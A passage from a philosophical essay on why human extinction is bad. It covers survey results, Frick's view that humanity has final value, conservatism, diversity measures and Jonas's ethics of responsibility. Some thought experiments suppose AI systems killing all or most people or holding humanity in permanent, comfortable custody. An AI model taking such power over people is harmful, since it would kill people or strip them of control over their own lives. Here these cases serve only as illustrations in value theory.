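| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of a long future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first reaction. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future. The increase among participants who received a reminder supports this. The effect of sterility was less consistent, falling just short of statistical significance in the American sample.

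The further increase from the reminder to the utopia suggests that many people care about how good the future would be as well as whether there is one. It doesn't show that they care only about welfare, because the utopian future was better in every way, and participants could have imagined it as freer and more varied as well as happier. Participants who read the utopian version were also told that humanity would recover, whereas those who read the reminder were told only that it could. The utopian version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Any of these details might have changed people's answers. No participants were shown a long, comfortable future under permanent rule by others, which would have been a better test of whether they valued survival or freedom.

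More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) repeated the simpler question in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66% to 70% of people thought extinction within about a century would be bad, and between a fifth and just over a quarter thought it would be neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Human progress is close to Parfit's ideal goods. Participants also tended to think extinction would be bad even if it was painless. An equivalence theorist would disagree if nobody died early. But the researchers did not ask whether extinction was uniquely bad, so their surveys don't replicate the comparison that Parfit cared about.

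The zebra result is harder to explain by lost achievements. Zebras have no sciences or arts, and participants heard nothing about a happier future for them, yet participants were more likely to judge extinction uniquely bad when it happened to zebras than when it happened to humans. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people feel less strongly about individual zebras and so pay less attention to their deaths. Or some participants may have wanted zebras to continue to exist, whether or not this added to the world's happiness.

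## The value of humanity itself

Someone can want zebras to continue to exist without wanting as many zebras as possible. Frick recommends a similar attitude toward our own species. Sustaining humanity requires some new people in each generation, but in his view it gives us no reason to create as many as possible.

His view helps with a puzzle about timing. Suppose a hundred trillion happy people could live either over the next million years or within a single century followed by extinction, and they would be equally happy either way. The total view ranks the two histories equally, but many people would prefer the longer one. The value of sustaining humanity can explain this preference, while the value of additional lives can't.

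We can set out Frick's argument as follows.

1. Humanity has final value.
2. If something has final value and can last a long time with proper care, the appropriate response includes trying to make it last.
3. Humanity can last a long time with proper care.
4. So people have reason to try to make humanity last.

Frick deliberately doesn't say how strong this reason is or exactly what it is a reason to do. In the childlessness case, he can regret that humanity is ending without claiming that any particular couple should have had a child.

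### Humanity compared with languages and works of art

In a passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick supports the first premise by pointing to humanity's "unique capacities for complex language use and rational thought". He also cites its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history.

The second premise relies on a distinction Frick takes from Scanlon, between values that people should promote and values that they should respect and protect. For example, someone who values friendship doesn't drop one friend to make two new ones. Frick thinks it is also fitting to respect and protect natural wonders, great works of art, cultures, species and languages. He makes an exception, which he credits to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, for things that are brief by nature, such as a concert, which people can savour without wanting it to go on forever.

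Humanity seems more like a language than a concert, since it has already lasted a long time. But the ability to last may not be enough reason for something to continue. A television series can run for decades with proper care, and the people who love it most may still want it to stop while it's good. Someone could feel the same way about humanity. Frick would have to explain why a good ending matters for a series but not for a species, perhaps because each generation of people has lives of its own and doesn't exist to complete a story.

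Frick's argument doesn't require any premise about variety, even though he draws comparisons with cultures and languages, which often come up in arguments for diversity. A woman who values Basque for its own sake may not care how many other languages there are, and if Basque were the last language on Earth, she would have the same reason to preserve it. The argument does have an implication for the uniformity case, however, because if each culture has final value, people have reason to regret the disappearance of each one, even if they give no weight to variety as such.

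Frick also does not list freedom among the things that make humanity valuable. People need rational thought and sensitivity to moral reasons to direct their own lives, but they can have these capacities without being free, as prisoners do.

Finneron-Burns objects to a different part of the argument, Frick's claim that cherishing something doesn't commit anyone to wanting more instances of it. She thinks this makes sense only as a claim about individual *humans*, because there is only one humanity. But if people could respect the value of humans without creating more of them, they could let humanity die out, and Frick has told her he doesn't intend that conclusion. She notes that people can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another, but humanity is more like a forest, which disappears unless new trees replace the old ones.

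The forest comparison suggests a good reply. A forester who plants enough trees to keep the forest going needn't want as many trees as possible. Frick can similarly say that the reason to create people comes from the reason to sustain humanity, and so extends only to as many people as that requires. As Finneron-Burns points out, this doesn't settle how many people it takes to sustain humanity, but how many trees it takes to sustain a forest is unsettled too.

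### Keeping what already exists

Humanity might also have a special claim because it already exists. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a town could demolish its medieval church and build a slightly finer one. People may agree that the new church would be finer and still want to keep the old one, because they value it as the particular thing it is or because their grandparents married there. Cohen also considers the idea that people must accept some things as given rather than shape everything to their own purposes.

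Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes that this bias is not absolute. The town might reasonably demolish the church if it needed the site for a hospital. But in the childlessness case nothing replaces humanity, so even a weak bias would count against that outcome. Like Frick, Cohen needs no premise about freedom or diversity to reach this conclusion.

A critic might say that attachment distorts our judgement. Parents wouldn't swap their child for a happier one, but this may show only that they love their child, not that the swap would make the world worse. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) looks for a better justification and distinguishes three candidates: existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism. He finds problems with the first two and argues that the third can solve them. As its name suggests, object-affecting conservatism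 focuses on what happens to the valuable thing itself, so it may not depend on anyone's attachment to it.

Others think attachment is enough. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter when humanity disappears. He thinks people still have good personal reasons to care, because they want successors who will think about them and their work after they die. He regards this desire as a central and virtuous part of an ethical life, but warns that people can take it too far.

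Lenman's reason seems weaker than Frick's, because a person who wants to be remembered may be content with a few more generations. But each of those generations would probably want successors too, so there may never be a convenient time to stop. The two views differ most in the childlessness case. If the last generation doesn't mind having no successors, Frick's reason still applies but Lenman's doesn't.

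According to Fanciullo, Scheffler thinks people have both reasons based on their attachments and reasons based on the value of humanity itself, which would apply even to someone without those attachments. Scheffler is best known for a doomsday scenario in which people live out their normal lives but know that the Earth will be destroyed soon afterwards. He expects many of their activities would come to seem pointless. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, discusses the "afterlife conjecture" that Scheffler bases on this scenario, the conjecture that many of the ways people value things depend on the assumption that human beings will continue to exist. The "afterlife" is other people's lives after one's own death.

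In a passage quoted by Boston Review, Scheffler concludes that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to people than their own. He thinks the prospect of humanity's end might stop people from caring about their work and their friends, which the prospect of their own deaths doesn't usually do.

Like the despair of a last generation, this gives only living people grounds for complaint. The doomsday scenario is more useful as evidence that people already value humanity's survival for its own sake. But the evidence fits Lenman's view as well as Frick's, since people who wanted successors only for personal reasons would also despair.

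Scheffler's conjecture may also apply to the custody case. Someone who spends her life looking for a cure for cancer expects other people to continue her work. If AI systems took over all research, she might feel that her project had lost its point, even though humanity would survive. She could feel this way without caring about freedom, because she wanted human beings to find the cure.

### Unfinished work and past sacrifices

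In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's suggestion that extinction in the near future would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. Knutzen contrasts this with the view that extinction is bad because of the welfare humanity could otherwise have achieved. Similarly, a half-built cathedral is disappointing in a way that an empty field is not, even if the same congregation could have been equally happy at either site.

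Whether this argument depends on valuing freedom is determined by the task humanity has left to finish. Someone indifferent to freedom can want people to finish understanding the universe, but if the task is to build a just society, freedom is probably part of what remains to be achieved. Once people have completed the task, they would need another reason to continue, and if machines could complete it, humanity's survival might not be necessary.

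*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2020) points out that many of our ancestors gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the sake of later generations. Kaczmarek and Beard think that people who benefit from such sacrifices have a duty to make good use of them, and that causing human extinction would make the sacrifices less worthwhile. On their view, even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong those ancestors. This directly challenges the idea that nobody could object in the childlessness case.

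Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it's unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a farmer spent his life clearing stones from a field that went on to feed ten generations of his descendants, it seems odd to say that they squandered his efforts because there was no eleventh. Finneron-Burns also argues that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without enough support that people benefit from being brought into existence. If they don't, creating more people doesn't pass the farmer's gift on to them.

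The argument doesn't require valuing freedom or diversity if the sacrifices were made for people's survival or welfare. But many people died fighting slavery or tyranny, and they might think their sacrifice was wasted if humanity ended up comfortable but in permanent custody. The argument then also applies to permanent custody, but only for people who value freedom, because if freedom were worth nothing, keeping it wouldn't make anyone's death more worthwhile.

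### What has to survive?

So far we have taken it for granted that humanity survives if *Homo sapiens* does. Finneron-Burns tests this assumption with three cases.

In *Last Man Standing*, a catastrophe leaves only a few people alive, perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. The species has survived, yet Finneron-Burns doubts that people who worry about extinction would be reassured that a few happy people were left.

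In *The Stupid Virus*, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so people can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. Finneron-Burns adds that people could lose their intelligence by becoming too dependent on technology. Anyone who opposes extinction because it would prevent human achievement should think this loss of intelligence is no better than extinction.

In *Hell on Earth*, everyone's life is wretched, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Extinction would at least end the suffering and prevent more of it.

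Finneron-Burns thinks humanity has ended in all three cases. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, because she thinks this captures what people value about it. The table shows how these features apply to her cases and to the two test cases in which people survive.

| Case | Does *Homo sapiens* survive? | Can people reason? | Do people flourish? |
|---|---|---|---|
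| Last Man Standing | Yes, barely | Yes | Not much |
| The Stupid Virus | Yes | No | No, though they may be content |
| Hell on Earth | Yes | Yes | No |
| Custody | Yes | Yes | Only if people can flourish without freedom |
| Uniformity | Yes | Yes | Only if people can flourish without variety |

This leads to a dilemma. If "humanity" just means the species, then its survival can be worthless or worse, as in *Hell on Earth*. But if humanity must flourish in order to survive, and people can't flourish without freedom, then the case for survival already includes part of the case for freedom. The custody case would even count as the end of humanity, so anyone who opposed the end of humanity would oppose it by definition.

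Adding only reason to the definition avoids this problem. It explains what is wrong with *The Stupid Virus*, and people can reason whether or not they are free. But it doesn't help with *Hell on Earth*, where people can understand how miserable they are. In a recent paper announced by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. He wants to explain why it matters terribly if extinction prevents a utopia, but not if it prevents a dystopia. The mere presence of reasoning people can't explain the difference, since both futures contain them.

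Frick largely avoids the problem raised in *Hell on Earth* by saying that people have reason to ensure that humanity survives and flourishes, "not that humanity grimly soldiers on". Scheffler similarly wants future generations to live in conditions that help them flourish. Does valuing flourishing make their arguments depend on freedom?

Frick expressly takes no position on what makes a person's life go well, so his argument is compatible with different accounts of flourishing. Suppose people flourish if they have good health, friends, and time for music and learning. Extinction would end all of this, so the argument against extinction still works for someone who gives freedom no weight. But people in the custody case have these things too, so on this account they are flourishing. Frick's argument would apply against custody only if flourishing included running one's own affairs, and someone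 indifferent to freedom would reject that premise.

She might still worry that custody would turn into *The Stupid Virus*. If AI systems made every important decision for centuries, people might lose the ability to think for themselves. Frick could count this as a loss of what makes humanity valuable. But the objection depends on the prediction that people would lose this ability, and it would fail if the AI systems gave everyone an excellent education.

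### Weighing humanity against bad lives

Fanciullo thinks any value humanity has beyond its members' welfare will be difficult to weigh against that welfare. He first compares a future in which people go on being born forever, but all their lives are miserable, with one in which humanity dies out gently in about 2200. He thinks extinction would clearly be better, and expects Frick and Scheffler to agree. He expects the same answer if every future life would be only just *not* worth living. But if every life would be only just worth living, he thinks it would be better for humanity to continue.

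He then changes the lives one at a time, from just worth living to just not worth living. At some point, humanity's continuing must stop being better than extinction. A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose there will be a trillion people, half with a lifetime welfare of 1 and half with −1, so that their total welfare is zero. Let *H* be the additional value of humanity's existence, measured in the same units. If we change *k* of the good lives into bad ones, total welfare falls to −2*k*, and humanity's continuing is better than extinction only if

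*H* − 2*k* > 0, or *k* < *H*/2.

If *H*, the value of humanity itself, is 2, changing a single life is enough to cancel it out, so *H* seems too small to matter. If *H* is 2 billion, it takes a billion such changes. Fanciullo can't see how anyone could justify a particular number, such as 2 billion rather than 2 million. On the view that only welfare counts, *H* is zero and this problem doesn't arise.

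Frick and Scheffler could reply that some values can only be compared imprecisely. Fanciullo uses Parfit's example of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. Perhaps neither was, but they weren't exactly equal either, since one more good paper wouldn't have made Einstein the greater. Humanity's survival with slightly negative total welfare might be "imprecisely equal" to extinction in the same way. But if we imagine lives getting steadily worse, extinction eventually becomes better, and Fanciullo again asks at what point this happens.

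This is a real difficulty, but other values raise it too. People who value both honesty and kindness can't say exactly how unkind the truth must be to justify a lie, yet most still think both matter. Replacing *H* with the value of freedom or diversity wouldn't help, because we would have to weigh that against bad lives too. Fanciullo says he has shown only that we should be suspicious of the additional value, not that it doesn't exist.

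### Making humanity's value conditional

In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo distinguishes two ways in which humanity could have additional value. On *outright* value views, humanity has this value whatever people's lives are like, though enough misery can outweigh it. On *conditional* value views, humanity has it only if some condition is met, for example that total welfare isn't negative. Frick writes that if people's lives were very bad, the reason to sustain humanity would presumably be "outweighed or cancelled". His view is an outright value view if the reason is outweighed and a conditional one if it is cancelled.

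Fanciullo now thinks that the recent objections are problems for outright views, and concedes that many conditional views can avoid them entirely. In his earlier paper he argued that if humanity has additional value only when total welfare isn't negative, that value amounts to no more than the difference one barely good life makes. But this is true only when we ask whether a future is better than extinction. The size of *H* also affects how much people should give up to make extinction less likely.

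Suppose the future would contain 10 million units of welfare, and people now alive could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point by giving up 1 million units. If only welfare counts, the expected gain is 1% of 10 million, or 100,000 units, which is too small to justify the sacrifice. If humanity's existence adds a further value, *H*, of a billion units, the expected gain is 10.1 million, and people should make the sacrifice. So *H* can be very important even though it disappears as soon as total welfare falls below zero.

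The sudden disappearance is awkward, however, because if total welfare is exactly zero, making one person's life slightly worse would destroy a billion units of value. It would be more believable for humanity's value to increase gradually as people's lives improve, but supporters of this view would have to say how quickly it increases. Fanciullo ends by sketching a challenge that conditional views must still address, so he doesn't regard their advantage over outright views as decisive.

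A condition can also refer to freedom, as when someone holds that humanity's existence has final value only if people can direct their own lives. The table shows when humanity would have its additional value in the future under different conditions, leaving out people's welfare.

| Future | No condition | Only if lives are worth living | Only if people are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and flourishing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
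| Free but miserable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Custody | Yes | Yes | No |
| Childlessness, after the last death | No | No | No |

If humanity's additional value depends on its freedom, custody would destroy as much of that value as extinction would. This explains how an outcome in which nobody dies could be a catastrophe on the same scale as extinction. But it also means that humanity's additional value gives no reason to prefer custody to the childlessness case.

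On the total view, the welfare of trillions of comfortable people could still make custody much better than extinction. Frick can't say this as easily, because he thinks adding happy people to the world is often neither better nor worse. If he made humanity's value conditional on freedom, he would have little reason to prefer thousands of years of comfortable human life to a peaceful end. That is hard to accept, since people in custody would still fall in love, raise children and write songs. It is more plausible that losing freedom removes only some of humanity's value.

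History also makes it hard to believe that humanity has value only while people are free. For long periods most people have lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and many have been slaves. On this view, there would have been little reason at those times to care about humanity's survival for its own sake. A supporter could answer that humanity kept its value because people might one day become free. That answer doesn't apply to the custody case, because the AI systems' control is permanent.

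Someone who gives freedom no weight has no reason to adopt such a condition. She can still oppose extinction on the grounds that humanity has final value, or that it has this value when people's lives are worth living. But she would then have to say that a permanently powerless humanity is as valuable as a free one.

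## Diversity as a reason to preserve humanity

Diversity is a property of a collection, so no single language or person can have it. Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, compares it to equality, which nobody can find by examining people one at a time. If Basque were the last language on Earth, someone who valued linguistic diversity would think that most of what mattered had already been lost.

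A collection can become less diverse even if each of its members improves. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which people with access to an AI model's ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike.

### Why value diversity?

Diversity is often useful. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people make mistakes and usually see only part of the truth, so society should let them try different "experiments of living" and find out in practice which work. He believed Europe owed its progress to its "plurality of paths", because each class and nation had found something valuable that others could later adopt.

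Diversity can also work as insurance. *Economic Profitability Versus Ecological Entropy* (2000) analyses how farmers who plant more and more of a single crop increase the risk that one disease will ruin everyone's harvest. People who all rely on the same belief run a similar risk if the belief is wrong.

A different reason to value diversity is that it is part of a good life. Mill thought that when people develop their own characters, they make human life richer for everyone and the human race "infinitely better worth belonging to". A woman who befriends someone from a very different culture may learn something useful, but she may also enjoy knowing someone who sees the world differently. On this view, the friendship makes her life better even if she never uses anything she learns.

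Finally, diversity might be valuable for its own sake, even if it makes nobody's life go better. Livermore imagines a society that can send out ships, each of which will become a permanent colony of about a million people. It could populate every ship with copies of the same million embryos, or give each ship its own embryos. Copying is much easier, so it would allow more colonies and more happy people, but the colonies would be extremely similar. Livermore stipulates that the extra colonies more than make up for the risk that one problem will destroy many of them, and that the colonists don't mind having near-duplicates elsewhere. Anyone who still thinks the varied colonies would be better in some way values diversity for its own sake.

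Livermore values variety of *experience*. He thinks the loss of a species is bad to the extent that its members experienced the world in their own way, and he says the same about lost languages, religions and ways of life. He cites an estimate that 90% of the languages people now speak will be extinct or severely endangered within a century. In the version of his view he finds most plausible, only variety among good experiences counts; otherwise, a person could improve the world by suffering in an unusual way.

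### Counting cultures

To say how much diversity a disaster would destroy, we need a way to measure it. One common measure is the *effective number of types*:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

Here *p* is the share of the population in a given type, and we add up *p* ln *p* over all the types. If there are 100 cultures of equal size, *D* is 100. If 90% of people belong to one culture and 10% to another, *D* is only about 1.4. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains that *D* is the number of types in an equally diverse collection where every type is equally common. A simple count would give two cultures however small the second one was, because, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) notes, it ignores the balance between types.

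Suppose the world's eight billion people belong to 100 cultures of 80 million each. The table shows how different events would change the score. The formula doesn't apply when nobody is left, so we give extinction a score of zero.

| Event | Deaths | Effective number of cultures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone in one culture | 80 million | 99 |
| AI kills 99% of every culture | 7.92 billion | 100 |
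| All cultures peacefully merge into one | None | 1 |
| AI kills everyone | 8 billion | 0 |

If there are 100 cultures of 80 million people each, killing 99% of the people in each leaves 800,000. Every culture still has a 1/100 share of the population, so the diversity score doesn't change. Peacefully merging all the cultures into one kills nobody but removes 99% of the diversity that extinction would.

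These results don't depend on this particular formula. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) sets out a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. All of them give a score of 100 when there are 100 equally common types and 1 when there is only one type.

### How different are the kinds?

The effective number treats any two types as equally different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes this as a shortcoming of the whole family of such measures. A world that spoke only Danish and Norwegian would get the same score as one that spoke only Danish and Japanese, if the speakers were divided in the same proportions.

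In 1992 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure of diversity based on the distance between each pair of types. Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve?*, applied it to the fifteen species of wild crane, using the mismatch between two species' DNA as the distance between them. When a species dies out, the loss of diversity is roughly its distance from its closest surviving relative. The hooded crane is 7 units from the Eurasian crane, so its extinction would reduce diversity only slightly. The black crowned crane is 86 units from its closest relative, the grey crowned crane, so its extinction would reduce diversity about twelve times as much. If the grey crowned crane had already died out, the black crowned crane's closest relative would be 336 units away, and its extinction would be an even greater loss.

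If we measure diversity this way, the amount lost through human extinction depends on who is left. Suppose chimpanzees experience the world in a way that is 10 units from ours, and no other surviving kind is closer. Human extinction would then reduce diversity by about 10 units. If there were also conscious AIs only 2 units from us, it would reduce diversity by about 2. If the AIs were instead 30 units from both humans and chimpanzees, human extinction would still reduce diversity by about 10, but the arrival of the AIs would already have added about 30, so the world would end up more diverse than it was before the AIs existed, even without humans. Livermore accepts that diversity gives us some reason to create new kinds of mind, if they can have experiences, but he adds that the risks may outweigh the benefits.

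Weitzman also warns that people often say "diversity" when they mean something else. They may say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity, but really want to save it because it is beautiful or majestic. Similarly, someone who regrets the loss of human diversity may really be thinking of how good human music and science are. That concern is closer to Frick's claim that humanity itself has final value.

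### What diversity adds to the case against killing

We can turn the value of diversity into an argument against extinction.

1. It is good for its own sake that there are many kinds of good lives.
2. If humanity died out, all the human kinds would disappear.
3. Nothing else would add as much diversity in their place.
4. So human extinction would be bad in at least one way, even apart from the deaths it involved.

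Someone can accept every premise without giving any weight to freedom or to the survival of humanity for its own sake. The third premise is true by definition in the killing case, where nothing of moral value remains. It is less certain in the childlessness case, because other animals would still exist. *Is Extinction Bad?*, an article for the Institute of Art and Ideas, points out that the extinction of one species can make room for others. It also reports that only 4% of the world's mammals by weight are wild, and the rest are humans and their livestock. If people peacefully died out, other species might spread and diversify. Someone could welcome this if they value the diversity of all life, but not if they value the diversity of *human* life in particular.

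Even in the killing case, the argument from diversity leaves out what most people would find worst, which is the deaths themselves. An AI could kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand members of each culture in a reserve, and little diversity would be lost. Someone who opposed extinction only for the sake of diversity would have little reason to object. Livermore can still say that the deaths matter, because he wants diversity to count alongside people's welfare. He discusses a smaller version of the problem, in which there is only enough medicine to save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large and uniform one. Diversity gives us a reason to save the small group, but Livermore concedes that the duty to treat people with equal respect may be strong enough to override that reason.

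Diversity helps explain Parfit's view that the last 1% of deaths would make more difference than the first 99%. In our example, the first 7.92 billion deaths leave the score at 100, and the last 80 million bring it down to zero. This gives people a reason to agree with Parfit even if they don't think the world gets better when happy people come into existence.

But the explanation depends on how diverse humanity is when it dies out. If everyone had already merged into one culture, extinction would reduce the score only from 1 to 0. It is hard to believe that killing eight billion people would be a much smaller loss because they shared a culture.

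### When everyone survives but becomes alike

Mill complained that people in his time were becoming more alike, reading the same things, going to the same places and having the same hopes and fears. AI could add to this. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 2,200 college admissions essays, some written by people and others by the language model GPT-4. Each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. The researchers tried to make the model's essays more varied by changing its instructions and settings, but still concluded that widespread use of such models might reduce creative diversity.

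That study compared people with a model, so it doesn't show what happens when people write with a model's help. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes a study in which Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same. Having a choice of models may not prevent this, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that texts people write with AI converge in style even when they use models from different companies. But people who write alike may still think differently, and none of this research shows people converging on one outlook, let alone permanently.

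In the uniformity case, they have done that. Someone who values only survival may object that a single culture is fragile. Suppose each culture has a 10% chance per century of adopting a practice that kills all its members. If there are 100 cultures with independent risks, the chance that all of them do so in the same century is one in 10¹⁰⁰, compared with 10% if there is only one culture.

But diversity can also make extinction more likely. Suppose instead that each culture has a 1% chance of releasing a pathogen that kills everyone. With 100 independent cultures, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a single culture. So someone who values only survival should prefer many cultures if their mistakes stay local, but may prefer one if a single mistake can kill everyone. Building a dangerous superintelligence could be such a mistake.

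She might also worry that people who think alike will miss discoveries they need, such as a cure for a new disease. Mill thought agreement was undesirable unless people reached it by comparing opposing opinions as fully and freely as possible. Even then, he expected good beliefs and practices to become mechanical without original people to keep them alive. If everyone came to agree after a fair debate, their great-grandchildren might no longer know why they believed what they did.

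Now suppose that none of this happens. The single culture is cautious and keeps making discoveries, and it uses AI systems to test its beliefs against every alternative anyone can think of. Someone who values only survival then has no reason to object. If having one culture prevented wars, she might even prefer it.

Someone who thinks diversity is part of a good life can still object that nobody in this world ever meets a person with a different outlook, though this may be a small loss in an otherwise happy life. Mill also argued that people need different ways of life because different things make them happy, just as they need boots of different sizes. That argument is weaker if people's tastes have converged along with their culture.

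For someone who values diversity for its own sake, the size of the loss depends on what she counts. If she counts cultures, the merger reduces the number from 100 to 1. Livermore prefers to compare whole lives, which might still be quite varied. People who share a culture and an outlook can have different jobs and friends, and one may lose a child while another lives to see her great-grandchildren.

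### Is diversity only useful?

Many people will doubt that anything of value is lost in this version of the uniformity case, perhaps because they think diversity has only instrumental value. For most of history, variety has helped people learn, avoid sharing the same mistakes and find lives that suit them, so it's not surprising that they like it. When philosophers ask them to imagine a world where variety has none of these benefits, they may still like it out of habit. And because diversity is a property of a collection, not of its individual members, its decline may not make anyone's life worse.

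If this view is correct, people who oppose extinction lose one argument. They can still appeal to the deaths of people now alive, the good future lives that extinction would prevent, or the value of humanity itself, but they would find it harder to explain why uniformity is bad.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill, argues that variety is valuable for its own sake. MacAskill compares two worlds with the same enormous number of people. In *Variety*, people lead very good lives that differ greatly from one another. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in *Variety*. He thinks *Variety* is better, and not only because variety is useful. One of his reasons is that if people could live for an extraordinarily long time, most wouldn't choose to repeat the single best experience forever, even if they never got bored. He suggests that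 if variety is good within a life, it is probably good across lives too.

This reason isn't conclusive. Someone who repeats one experience forever misses others she could have had, but in *Homogeneity* each person lives a wonderful life once, and only someone who compared the lives would notice the repetition. MacAskill appeals to the idea that we should judge a world by imagining that we live through every life in it, but nobody actually lives through them all.

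Preferring *Variety* also means rejecting a principle that many people find attractive, namely that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose we raise everyone in *Variety* to the welfare of the best-off person there and leave their lives as different as before. This improves the world, since some people are better off and nobody is worse off. The improved world has the same number of people at each level of welfare as *Homogeneity*, so the principle implies that these two worlds are equally good, and therefore that *Homogeneity* is better than the original *Variety*. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by rejecting the principle, because the two worlds still differ in how varied their lives are.

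On his own view, each further near-duplicate of a good life or experience adds less value than the last. In a much simplified version, *x* units of welfare in lives of one kind contribute *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world. Eight units in a single kind would contribute 8/9, or about 0.89. The same eight units spread evenly across eight kinds would contribute 8 × ½, or 4.

In the version MacAskill favours, however, the value of near-duplicates hardly diminishes until there are very many of them. He suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit. In that case, eight billion people with one culture and one outlook would be almost as valuable as eight billion with a hundred cultures, if they were equally happy. Uniformity would become a serious loss only in a far larger civilisation, such as one that used most of its resources to run copies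 of the same digital mind.

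## Freedom as a reason to preserve humanity

People who oppose human extinction for the sake of freedom can mean several things by "freedom". Suppose Inês rents her house from a landowner who also employs her. He likes her and lets her do as she pleases.

If freedom is *non-interference*, Inês is completely free, because nobody stops or threatens her. The philosopher Philip Pettit would disagree, because he understands freedom as *non-domination*. The landowner dominates Inês because he could evict her whenever he liked. She would be free only if something reliably prevented him from doing that, such as a law that protected tenants.

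*Personal autonomy* means living by values that one would endorse on reflection. If Inês's parents taught her never to question her values, she may lack autonomy even after the landowner sells her the house. *Collective self-determination* means that people decide together about matters they share, such as whether their village should dam its river, though their decisions can still make Inês miserable.

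All of these differ from a more basic capacity, which even a prisoner has, to act for reasons instead of just following impulses. Philosophers sometimes call this capacity freedom too.

### Jonas on responsibility

The philosopher Hans Jonas based a duty to preserve humanity on this basic capacity. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) observed that older moral rules covered how people should treat those around them and were based on the assumption that there would always be people. Once technology could end humanity, people might have a duty to protect humanity's existence.

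Jonas didn't think Kant's ethics could explain this duty. Kant asked people to act only in ways they could consistently will everyone to act, but the idea of humanity ending involves no contradiction. A generation that gave up having successors in order to live well might be selfish without being inconsistent. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, to act so that the effects of one's actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

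He admitted in 1972 that he did not know how to justify such an ethics, but he offered a justification in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) and developed it in a 1992 book. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs his reasoning. A simplified version follows.

1. If a living thing is vulnerable and within someone's power, that person has a responsibility to care for it.
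2. Only beings who can look beyond their own interests can have responsibility, and humans are the only such beings we know of.
3. So if humanity died out, there would, as far as we know, be no responsibility left in the world.
4. Those who have responsibility ought to make sure that it doesn't disappear from the world.
5. So people ought to make sure that there will be human beings in the future.

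Jonas's main example of the first premise is a newborn baby, which will soon die if nobody cares for it. He thought anyone who looked at the baby would see that they ought to help. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people might feel no such responsibility, so the intuition can't support a universal duty. That standard seems too strict, because few moral claims could meet it.

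The fourth premise is harder to defend. Someone can feel responsible for every baby who is born and still see no duty to ensure that babies *will* be born. A lifeguard has a duty to the swimmers on her beach, but if everyone gives up swimming, she fails nobody by not training a replacement. *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, in The New Atlantis, quotes Benatar's question, "What is so special about a world that contains moral agents and rational deliberators?"

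Jonas could answer that other animals would still need protection after humanity had gone. But people have not protected them well. Korsgaard thinks that, given factory farming and the destruction of habitats, human extinction would be a blessing for almost all other animals. In any case, Jonas thought that people owed the duty to preserve humanity to the "Idea of Man", not to anyone who would benefit, and that the mere possibility of value made it better for there to be a world than nothing. He gives someone who doesn't already find this convincing little reason to change her mind.

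The argument is also weaker if humans aren't the only responsible beings. Torres describes a related "argument from cosmic significance", on which extinction would be bad if we are alone in the universe, because it would remove the only moral agents who will ever exist. We don't know whether we are alone, but if there is a one in ten chance that we are, extinction has at least a one in ten chance of ending morality everywhere. Someone who accepts Jonas's fourth premise therefore still has a reason to worry.

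Jonas's argument doesn't require anyone to value freedom for its own sake. Jonas treats the ability to look beyond one's own interests as a precondition of responsibility, and he values responsibility for its own sake. Even a slave can take responsibility for a sick child by giving her his food. Someone who doesn't care whether people run their own lives can therefore accept all five steps of the argument.

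She might not like what they imply. Jonas thought that humanity ought to continue "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness". He would apparently want people in Finneron-Burns's *Hell on Earth*, where everyone's life is wretched, to go on having children as long as they could still take responsibility for one another, a view few opponents of extinction would accept.

### Having a capacity without using it

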